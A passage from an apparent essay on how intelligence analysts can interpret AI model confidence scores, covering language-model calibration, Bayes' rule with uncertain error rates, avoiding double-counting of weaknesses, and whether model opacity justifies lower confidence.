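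Or she could ask the same question many times. Because the choice of each token is partly random, the answers can differ. The model's consistency is the share of answers that agree in meaning, so if 41 of 50 answers are "launcher", the consistency is 0.82. Repeating the question is a good way to expose guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But this method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. If translation software has already turned "long vehicle" into "launcher", the model may answer "launcher" all 50 times.

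*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares all three signals on the same 50 difficult science questions, using the model gpt-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. All three correlations are weak, and with 50 questions the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence did best on another measure, the number of errors that remain after the user discards the least certain answers. On competition mathematics, the model gave a readable confidence in only 3 of 50 cases, and those averaged 0.92 although it got almost every problem wrong.

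For models that read both images and text, the best measure of certainty seems to depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the probability of the answer had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of 16 model-dataset combinations without reasoning, while consistency was best in 13 of 16 with reasoning. One model's ECE for answer probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200 on visual mathematics problems when it reasoned first. A user who switches on reasoning to get better answers could therefore make the certainty score she relies on less accurate.

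### Why models sound sure when they are guessing

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a "base model" that predicts text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterward.

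More recent work found the same pattern in models other than GPT-4. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports over 650 experiments on models from several families, with questions from trivia to competition mathematics. The researchers took 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured whether each model's consistency matched its accuracy. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even very small ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

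The explanation starts from the pretraining penalty. Suppose a base model gives its favorite answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its penalty by moving some probability to other answers. Pretraining should make a change this easy, provided the model can predict its own mix of answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument and support the rest by experiment. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty, so they see no reason to expect calibration to survive it. Results from three versions of one model fit this account. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was trained on example answers and then on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

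Step-by-step reasoning also breaks the condition, for a different reason: on a hard problem, the model cannot predict its final answer until it has done the working. This can make the model underconfident as well as overconfident. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer from base models that reasoned first was usually right, but it made up only a weak plurality of their answers, so their consistency understated how often that answer was correct.

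Kalai and colleagues also argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If *t* is 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model would do better to abstain. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

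Wrong guesses are hard to tell from right ones because a made-up date has the same form as a real one. Kalai and colleagues also show why models are more likely to get some kinds of facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of what an intelligence analyst asks about, such as who commands a small unit, is probably closer to an obscure person's birthday, which rarely appears in the training text, than to Einstein's, which appears often.

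A model that learns to guess in exams could still attach a sensible percentage to a guess when asked, so the number it states may be useful. Whether current models do this has to be tested.

### How well does stated confidence work in current models?

The most encouraging results come from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant et al.), which put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Random answers with 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random answers with 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 because it gave nearly all its answers a confidence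 either near 25% or above 80%, and those above 80% were often wrong. It was one of Google's newest models at the time, so a newer model won't necessarily score better.

A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models mostly gave 25% on these, which is a good sign but may be a weaker one than it looks, because 25% is the obvious number for a guess among four options. The analyst's question about the long vehicle has no such obvious number. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the two leading models have low scores partly because they were right more often.

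Results on other tasks are less reassuring. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asks models to fill gaps in proofs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses real events that people bet on in prediction markets. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) includes logic problems and measures the model's confidence before and after it solves them.

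| Task | Model | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in proofs | GPT-5.2 | 0.12 |
| Gaps in proofs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Real-world events | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 |
| Real-world events | GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.395 |
| Logic, before solving | GPT-5.4 | 0.483 |
| Logic, before solving | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.341 |
| Logic, after solving | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.472 |

GPT-5.2 appears twice, though with different settings ("XHigh" means it reasons at great length). Its highest level of confidence was off by less than one percentage point on the proofs, but its error on real events was among the largest in the table. This suggests that a model's calibration depends on the kind of task, so a certificate that GPT-5.2 is "well calibrated" would mean little unless it specified the task.

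The forecasting questions are the closest to intelligence work, and the models did poorly on them. The events happened in 40% of cases, so a forecaster who always said 40% would have a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model tested that did better, and only slightly, with 0.227. GPT-5.2-XHigh scored 0.433, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

More reasoning does not reliably make a model's confidence more accurate. On the logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more overconfident after working out its answer, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). In *ConfidenceBench*, by contrast, GPT-5 had better Brier scores with its standard and high reasoning settings than with its low one. Training specifically for calibration does help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large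 Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it cut ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, though ECE was still 18.2 points on unfamiliar kinds. These figures are for a confidence measure that combines stated confidence with consistency.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and the distinction resembles the one between likelihood and confidence. "Aleatoric" uncertainty comes from noise in the case itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further data would allow a better prediction than 50%. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, gives the example of a model trained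 mainly on English that has to handle a language with little available text.

A single score mixes the two. An image model might give 0.60 because the picture is blurred and many similar pictures turned out either way, or because it has hardly ever met such a vehicle. One way to separate them is to train several models independently on the same task. If five models all give 0.60, the uncertainty is probably in the picture. If they give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is still 0.60, but the models disagree because the training data did not settle the matter. (Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all five may have learned the same mistake.)

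This looks much like analytic confidence. In particular, the spread between the five models resembles the range of reasonable opinion, one of the three meanings of the term that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish.

Epistemic uncertainty covers at most the model's part of the basis for the analyst's judgment, while analytic confidence has to cover all of it. For the model, the blur in the picture is irreducible noise, because more training won't make the picture sharper. The analyst may still be able to reduce that uncertainty, since another satellite pass might produce a clear picture tomorrow. And even if a group of well-trained models agreed perfectly about a picture that is four days old, the analyst should have low confidence that the launcher is there now.

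The split is also hard to apply to language models. A model's answers to the same question can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the facts, so *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classes that variation as mixed. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the split too crude for these models, and *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, concludes that sorting every uncertainty into one of two categories can create conflicts. An agency that converted a measure of "epistemic uncertainty" directly into a confidence level would be relying on a distinction that specialists have not settled.

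### What a calibrated score leaves out

Suppose the agency corrects its image model so that the top group of reports now scores 0.80 and 80% of them are right. The score is now a usable probability for that set of reports, but the analyst has to judge separately how far it applies to her case. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) notes that it remains unclear how analysts use such figures.

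The score doesn't account for whether the input is correctly labelled or current. If somebody attached the wrong coordinates to the picture, the model may correctly identify a launcher that is at another site. If the picture is old, 0.80 is the chance that a launcher was there on the day the satellite took it.

The model's certainty may also apply to a different question from the analyst's. The model has three categories, none of which is for inflatable decoys. If the people who marked the test pictures labeled convincing decoys "launcher", the model counts as correct whenever it does the same, so its calibration is measured against their labels. The commander wants to know whether a working missile system stands beside the shed, and even a perfect score for "launcher" would not establish that.

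A test set measures how often the model errs on the cases collected for it, but an opponent who wants to mislead the model can choose the cases it sees in use. He might place decoys at the sites where he expects a satellite to look. Far fewer than 80% of the model's reports could then be right, even though the test was conducted honestly and the arithmetic was correct.

Even without an opponent, the group's average accuracy may not fit an individual case. Suppose that 80 of the 100 reports in the top group came from desert sites and 20 from woodland, and that 72 of the desert reports and 8 of the woodland reports were right. With 80 of 100 right overall, a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated for the group, but the model was right 90% of the time in the desert and 40% of the time in woodland. If the shed is in woodland, 40% is the better figure, although it rests on only 20 cases. The agency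 has no figure for a shed in snow, because none of the reports came from snowy sites.

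## Which model errors change the likelihood, and which change the confidence?

Even an accurate figure such as "80% of the model's reports are right" may not hold at a new site, because it depends on how common launchers were among the sites where the agency tested the model. Suppose a model reports a launcher in 90% of the pictures that contain one (its detection rate) and in 5% of the pictures that don't (its false-alarm rate). If half of the sites have launchers, about 95% of its reports will be right. If one site in a hundred has a launcher, only about 15% will be right with the same model. To use the model's record for the shed, the analyst has to keep its error rates separate from her prior, the probability she would have given before she saw the report.

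### From a report to a probability

Say her prior is 10%, because about one in ten comparable sites has had a launcher. For 1,000 such sites, the error rates give these results on average:

| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a launcher | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Model reports nothing | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 reports, 90 are right, so a report raises the probability of a launcher from 10% to 67%. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

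> probability after a report = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the prior, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of sites with both a launcher and a report, and the denominator is the share of sites with a report, whether or not they have a launcher.

The rule is simpler in odds. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, meaning that a report is 18 times as probable if there is a launcher as if there isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is 67% again. This calculation doesn't use the model's score of 0.92. The score matters only if the agency has measured error rates separately for high-scoring reports, in which case the analyst should use those rates.

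People tend to overlook the prior. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the textbook example of a medical test that is right 95% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has only a 16% chance of having it.

The error rates also have to be measured, because theoretical rates can be very misleading. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2009 paper, tests a method for detecting whether a person's DNA is in a pooled sample. The method's nominal false-positive rate was one in a million, which would give a likelihood ratio of 990,000. In the best of the paper's tests, the measured rate was 13% and the likelihood ratio was 7.6. If the prior probability that the person's DNA is in the sample is 10%, a positive result raises it to almost 100% using the nominal rate,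 but to 46% using the measured one.

A known error rate therefore belongs in the likelihood. If thorough testing has shown that the model raises a false alarm on 5% of launcher-free pictures, the 67% already accounts for that, and the 5% is no reason to lower confidence as well. If equally thorough testing had shown a false-alarm rate of 30%, a report would raise the probability only to 25%, but the analyst would have just as much reason to trust that figure as the 67%.

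### When the false-alarm rate is itself uncertain

In practice somebody has to estimate the 5% from a limited number of tests. Two false alarms in 40 launcher-free pictures give 5%, and so do 200 in 4,000. The table gives a 95% interval for the true rate in each case, and the probability of a launcher at either end of it, keeping the 10% prior and the 90% detection rate:

| Test result | False-alarm rate | Probability of a launcher |
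|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms in 40 | 0.6% to 17% | 94% to 37% |
| 200 false alarms in 4,000 | 4.3% to 5.7% | 70% to 64% |

The interval excludes false-alarm rates that would make the test result surprising. If the true rate were above 17%, the model would have raised two or fewer false alarms in 40 pictures less than 2.5% of the time. After 40 tests, the probability of a launcher could be anything from "unlikely" to "very likely" on the American scale, whereas after 4,000 it stays within "likely".

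In April 2020, a study of coronavirus antibodies reached a conclusion that depended on an uncertain false-positive rate. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, and 50 of them, or 1.5%, were positive. After adjusting for the make-up of their sample, they concluded that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county's population had been infected. But the estimate of the test's false-positive rate, 0.5%, came from only 401 samples known to be negative, 2 of which had tested positive. A true rate of 1.5% would not be very surprising, and at that rate the test would produce about 50 positives even if nobody had been infected. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this uncertainty, their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 1.8%, so the data no longer supported the study's main claim.

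The detection rate is also uncertain, but it matters less here. If the model found 36 of 40 known launchers, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 76% to 97%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of a launcher after a report varies only from 63% to 68% over that interval. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) likewise finds that the number of known negatives matters most when a disease is rare. The detection rate matters more when the model reports nothing, because the probability of a launcher then depends on how often the model misses one. Over the same interval, that probability varies from about 0.3% to 2.7%, an eightfold difference.

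### Ignorance also moves the estimate

When a decision cannot wait, only the average of the possible probabilities matters, as it did for the commander who thought 50% and 90% equally likely. This is true even though an analyst with only 40 tests might want to give the commander the whole range, "37% to 94%". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, add that more credible figures should get more weight in the average. If 80% is twice as credible as 40%, the weighted average is 67%.

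They apply this to the estimates Barack Obama heard about the compound in Abbottabad. Figures of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69% if they are equally credible, but by their account Obama concluded the odds were about fifty-fifty. *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that reading of his remarks and quotes his complaint about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". The complaint makes sense even if the averaging is right, because an average doesn't show how much the estimates disagree.

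To give a single figure for the launcher, the analyst should put into Bayes' rule the chance that this model would report a launcher at an empty site, given everything she knows about the model. That chance is the average of all the possible false-alarm rates, weighted by their plausibility. Using the observed 5% instead would give 67%, but she doesn't know that the rate is 5%.

*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) sets out the standard way to do this. The analyst starts with a beta distribution whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, reflect how plausible each rate seemed before the tests. After *k* false alarms in *n* tests, the parameters become *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*, so the expected rate is

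> (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

If she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, *a* and *b* are both 1. After 2 false alarms in 40, the expected rate is 3/42, or 7.1%, and the probability of a launcher falls from 67% to 58%. After 200 in 4,000, the expected rate is 201/4,002, which is still 5.0%, and the probability stays at 67%.

She should average the rates, not the resulting probabilities of a launcher. Averaging the probabilities would give about 61%, which is slightly too high because a model with many false alarms is more likely to have produced a report, so the report is itself weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is high.

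The effect is clearest with an untested model. If every detection rate and false-alarm rate is equally plausible, both have an expected value of 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's report leaves the probability at 10%. The analyst might reasonably assume, however, that the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. The expected rates are then two thirds and one third, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability rises to 18%.

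Poorly known error rates generally pull the estimate back towards the prior and also lower confidence. The size of the first effect depends on what the analyst assumed about the error rate before the tests. Treating a 90% false-alarm rate as being as plausible as a 5% one is pessimistic about any model that an agency would put into service. If she had good results from similar models, and counted them as worth 100 tests with 2 false alarms, her expected rate after 2 false alarms in 40 tests would be 4/140, or 2.9%, and the probability of a launcher would be 78%. With 4,000 tests, the same assumption would leave the probability at 67%. After only 40 tests, two sensible analysts can get 58% and 78% from the same results, which is another sign that the evidence is weak.

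In a related example from medical statistics, simulations in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) produced a lower estimate of how many people were infected when fewer samples were used to measure the test's false positive rate, even though the assumed distribution of that rate stayed centered on the same value. Uncertainty about an error rate can therefore change an estimate even when the rate's average stays the same.

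The confidence half of the rule is about what further testing might do. Suppose the agency can run the model on 40 more launcher-free pictures before the commander decides:

| False alarms in the 40 new tests | Probability of a launcher, 40 earlier tests | Probability of a launcher, 4,000 earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 67% |
| 6 | 48% | 66% |

Under the uniform starting assumption, the analyst with only 40 earlier tests should expect a roughly 10% chance of no new false alarms and a 16% chance of six or more, given that the model has reported a launcher. Either result would change her estimate substantially. The extra pictures would be of little use to the analyst with 4,000 tests. The first analyst's low confidence fits two of the three meanings of confidence in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*: responsiveness to new information and range of reasonable opinion.

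A different kind of follow-up would help both analysts. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* suggests giving everyone who tests positive an independent second test, which would remove almost all the false positives. If a second check of the shed had the same error rates as the model and made its mistakes independently, agreement would raise 67% to 97%. (Two models that learned from similar pictures may well not be independent.)

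### Counting one weakness twice

The 58% already includes a reduction from 67% because the model had only 40 tests. An analyst who forgets this can easily reduce the figure again. She might feel that 58% is still too high for such a lightly tested model, so she takes the cautious end of the interval, 37%, and writes "unlikely". She then adds "low confidence", which the commander may take to mean that the true figure is lower still, and he reduces it a third time. Each of them has a plausible reason, but the shortage of tests justified only the first reduction.

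Forensic scientists have had a similar argument about whether experts who give courts a likelihood ratio, such as one for a DNA match or a fragment of glass, should attach an interval to it. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, argue that a probability is a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows, and that nobody can hold two different degrees of belief in the same thing. On their view there is no true likelihood ratio to estimate, so the expert should give the court one number. Taylor and Balding (2020), in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, also oppose giving both a ratio and a numerical measure of its uncertainty, because the ratio already includes the uncertainty. They recommend sensitivity analysis instead, checking how the result changes under different assumptions. A reply to Taroni and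 colleagues, *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), accepts the likelihood-ratio framework but disagrees with them about parameter uncertainty.

Taroni and colleagues are right that a confidence level should not change the analyst's 58%. But while a court usually has to decide on the evidence in front of it, a commander who can wait also needs to know how far the estimate could still move, which the confidence level indicates. The same weakness can properly affect both the probability and the confidence level, but it should lower the probability only once.

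Analysts can also count surprise twice. Under the US Army's manual, collectors of human intelligence grade each report with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the content. In their 2012 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that both grades measure how accurate the report is likely to be, and that the number gets worse if the report conflicts with other information. An analyst who applied this habit to the image model would distrust its report because launchers are rare at such sites. The 10% prior already accounts for their rarity, so if she also halved the likelihood ratio from 18 to 9, her answer would wrongly fall from 67% to 50%.

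Caution about consequences should not affect the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that cautious people lower their estimates of good outcomes and raise their estimates of bad ones. An analyst worried about a strike on an empty shed would lower a 58% estimate, and one worried about troops within range of a launcher would raise it, so their commanders would get different probabilities for the same launcher. The commander should weigh how bad each mistake would be when deciding whether to strike.

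The simplest protection is to write down where each weakness was counted. For the model with 40 tests, the record might look like this:

| Weakness | Effect on the likelihood | Effect on the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises false alarms | Observed rate of 5% gives 67% | None |
| Only 40 tests measured that rate | Expected rate of 7.1% lowers 67% to 58% | Lower, because more tests could move the estimate a long way |
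| Launchers are rare at such sites | Already in the 10% prior | None |
| The 10% prior is partly a guess | None, if 10% is her best estimate | Lower |
| The test pictures show different terrain | None, unless she has grounds for another rate | Lower |
| A strike on an empty shed would be costly | None | None |

A colleague who wants to lower the 58% can then see whether his reason is already on the list. The record also exposes weaknesses that nobody counted because each person assumed someone else had. Recording the source of the 10% prior helps too, because if that figure already reflects an earlier report from the same model about the same shed, the analyst is using the model's evidence twice and the probability will be too high.

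### What the test results cannot settle

The 4,000 tests measure how often the model raises false alarms, but not how common launchers are. Even with the false-alarm rate well measured, a prior of 5% leads to a probability of 49% and a prior of 20% leads to 82%. This range is far wider than the 64% to 70% that came from the tests alone. An analyst who thinks 5% and 20% equally plausible can average them to 12.5% and get 72%, so she can still calculate a probability when she is unsure of the prior. But if the two figures are only her impressions of a region that nobody has studied, the result still depends heavily on them, and good testing of the model is not enough for high confidence in the judgment.

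She can't easily infer the prior from the model's output either. If the model reported launchers at 240 of 1,000 sites instead of the expected 135, the false-alarm rate might be about 17%, or launchers might be more than twice as common as she thought. Gelman and Carpenter describe the same limit in disease testing, where the number of positive results alone can't determine both how common the disease is and how often the test gives false positives and false negatives.

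The interval of 4.3% to 5.7% also assumes that the shed resembles the test pictures. The revised Santa Clara study made a similar assumption when it combined results from 13 sets of known negatives as if they all had the same false-positive rate, which the data did not fit. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), a blog post, widened the study's interval of 0.7–1.8% to 0.3–2.4%, mostly to allow for error rates that differ between laboratories. When Gelman and Carpenter let the rates vary with only weak assumptions about how much, the upper end of their interval rose to 16%, largely because only three studies had measured what share of infections the test detects. When they assumed that the rates vary only modestly, the interval shrank to 0.1–2.1%. That assumption was reasonable, but it came more from their knowledge of such tests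 than from the data.

For the image model, the number of different settings in the test set therefore matters as well as the number of pictures. If all 4,000 pictures came from one stretch of desert, they count as a single observation of how the false-alarm rate varies from place to place. Suppose the shed is in woodland, and the analyst thinks the rate there is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Her expected rate is then 12.5%, and the probability of a launcher is 44%. The arithmetic is still sound, but the 20% and the even odds are her own assumptions, and the 4,000 tests provide no evidence about either.

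## Does opacity by itself justify lower confidence?

An analyst whose test results all come from the desert could try to judge whether they apply in woodland by finding out how the model recognizes a launcher. If it responds to the shape of the vehicle, the results probably apply. If it responds to tracks in the sand, they probably don't. With an opaque model, she can't tell which it responds to. Whether that justifies lower confidence in judgments that rely on such a model depends partly on why she can't tell.

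### Why an analyst can't follow a model

A model can be opaque to an analyst because the vendor withholds the code, the training pictures and its own test results as trade secrets. It can also be opaque because she has every document but lacks the skill to use them, or because nobody, however skilled, can follow the computation.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) introduced philosophers' usual terms for opacity. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements that bear on whether to believe its result. It is "essentially" opaque if, given her nature, she could not know them all. Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) distinguishes between having no access to the steps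 of a process and having access to all of them but being unable to check them in any reasonable time. An agency that has every parameter of its image model is in the second position.

For cases like the ones tested, good tests can make up for secrecy, lack of technical skill and a computation nobody can follow. The agency can measure a model's false-alarm rate without seeing the code, by checking the model's output on pictures whose contents the agency already knows. The analyst can then use that rate without knowing how a neural network works.

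But secrecy causes some problems that testing can't fix. If the vendor won't reveal its training pictures, the agency may unknowingly test the model on pictures it was trained on, and the results will look too good. If the vendor updates the model without telling the agency, last year's error rates were measured on a different model. The agency can remedy both problems by demanding disclosure in the contract.

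### What the analyst loses

A model can score well for a bad reason. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a well-known classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the picture. Such a model would do well on a test set where most of the wolves stood in snow.

Suppose the image model has a similar flaw. With the 10% prior and the error rates used earlier, it reports a launcher at 135 of every 1,000 sites, and 90 of those reports are right. Now suppose that some reports are responses to the vehicle and others to its surroundings, such as fresh tracks and a cleared patch of ground:

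| What the model responded to | Correct reports | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| The surroundings | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| All reports | 90 | 45 | 67% |

If an analyst could see what the model had responded to, she would put the chance of a launcher at either 90% or 20%, depending on what it was. Without that information, she should say 67%, because two thirds of such reports are correct. The model's opacity is no reason to lower that figure.

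The effect on her confidence depends on what she means by the word. If she means how stable her estimate is, it matters whether a specialist could find out by tomorrow what the model had responded to. If so, her estimate is about to move a long way up or down, which makes it unstable. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this responsiveness to new information. If nobody can find out before the decision, the 67% is stable, at least on this point. Strangely, opacity is therefore a better reason to call an estimate unstable when somebody could remove it. If she means how strong the evidence is, it is equally weak in both cases, because the model may have responded to the ground and not the vehicle.

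This example assumes that the shed resembles the tested sites. If it doesn't, opacity matters more. Durán describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software included a module from the older Ariane 4. The module had worked well on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that one part of the program could store, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. The module's track record did not reveal the problem, but formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have. If an image model works only on sandy sites, no line of code sets that limit. The analyst can see that her picture shows trees, but not whether the trees affect the model's result.

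Mixed inputs are a separate problem, and perhaps a worse one. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, an Alan Turing Institute study for British intelligence bodies, point out that a model's output may combine sources of varying reliability, and that one model's output may become another's input. A language model might receive a clear photograph, a rumor and a machine translation, and then write that a launcher is probably present. If the rumor's author turned out to be a liar, an analyst working by hand could drop the rumor and reassess the rest. She can't remove the rumor's influence from the model's sentence, though she can rerun the model without the rumor if she knows it was included. Testing helps less here than with the image model, because the mixture is different every time and there may be no set of similar cases from which to estimate an error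 rate.

### The Turing Institute's objection

Hughes and colleagues conclude that basing strategic decisions solely on complex, non-interpretable systems would seriously challenge analytical rigour, source validation and transparency, but say such systems may be valuable earlier in the process. The officials and analysts who took part in the research expected "human-interpretable reporting" to corroborate a model's output before it informed a high-stakes decision.

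Part of this objection is unrelated to opacity, since "sole basis" would be a worrying phrase whatever the source. Few analysts would want a government to go to war on the word of a single human informant. But requiring interpretable corroboration is stricter than requiring more sources, because two opaque models that agreed would not satisfy it. The stricter requirement seems right if the two models learned from similar pictures. If tests had shown that their errors were independent, however, their agreement would be strong evidence even though nobody could explain either model.

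Hughes and colleagues also expect that the demand may change as people become familiar with AI. Familiarity might make officials more comfortable, but it won't lower the model's false-alarm rate. If the demand fades only because officials have become familiar with AI, part of it was about comfort.

They see risks in both using and avoiding AI. A black box may add unnecessary risk where an explainable method could answer the question fully, but an agency that doesn't use a helpful model may miss something. An analyst who reads fifty pictures by eye uses a transparent method, but she has no evidence from the other ten thousand she never gets to.

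### Well-tested things that nobody can explain

Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. They relied on evidence that patients got better. Doctors have also made serious mistakes by trusting explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

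Some writers on medical AI even call a preference for explainable models a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy. For example, suppose the agency replaced the launcher model with an explainable one that has the same detection rate but twice the false-alarm rate, 10% instead of 5%. The probability of a launcher after a report would fall from 67% to 50%, so half of the reports would be wrong, even though the agency could explain all of them.

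*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to the charge of prejudice by defending the value of interpretability, partly because clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. That preference may be a good reason to build an interpretable system, but it doesn't show that a thoroughly tested black box supplies weak evidence. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This is close to the Turing Institute's distinction between a sole basis and one input among several.

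The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug company can enroll hundreds of patients and see who recovers, but an intelligence agency may never learn whether there was a launcher in the shed. Unlike a disease, an adversary can also learn how the model performed in tests and disguise its equipment to evade detection.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's general argument for trusting opaque computations starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more probable if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced the cup by luck.

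On the standard version, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. This is no use to an analyst, who has to defend her confidence level to other people. Durán and Formanek therefore add a requirement in their version, computational reliabilism: the user must be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They name four places to look for them, which can be applied to the launcher model:

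- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematics it is supposed to carry out. Validation compares its results with the world, in this case with sites where somebody later looked inside the shed.
- Robustness analysis. If several models with substantially different structures all report a launcher, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one of them.
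- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself because one expert's view may be idiosyncratic.

They developed this list for simulations, and it fits an image model less well. A simulation of airflow starts from equations that physicists already trust, so engineers can verify the program against those equations. No equation defines what a launcher looks like. Engineers can verify that the training software works as designed, but they need validation to find out whether the trained model has learned the right thing. The argument for trusting an opaque image model therefore depends more on tests against real cases than the argument for trusting a simulation does.

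Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea but think it leaves out the user. A person forms the belief after reading the system's output, so the person and the system together must be reliable. In their example, a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone familiar with the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can thus be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable process for the other. An agency that tests only its model therefore hasn't tested whether its analysts use the output reliably. Most users can't judge the system for themselves, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that they need independent certification of it.

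They also argue that the higher the moral stakes, the more often a process must be right to count as reliable. That makes sense for deciding whether to act, but the harm an error would cause should affect the commander's decision, not the confidence level.

### Rare but absurd errors

Humphreys later raised an objection that Durán considers a compelling challenge. If face-recognition software almost always identifies the right suspect, one terrible misidentification would hardly change its success rate, yet Humphreys thinks it could be enough to stop us calling the software reliable. He calls such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán responds by linking them to inadequate, incorrect or missing reliability indicators (the grounds for thinking the algorithm reliable) and setting conditions for suspending or revising trust in the algorithm.

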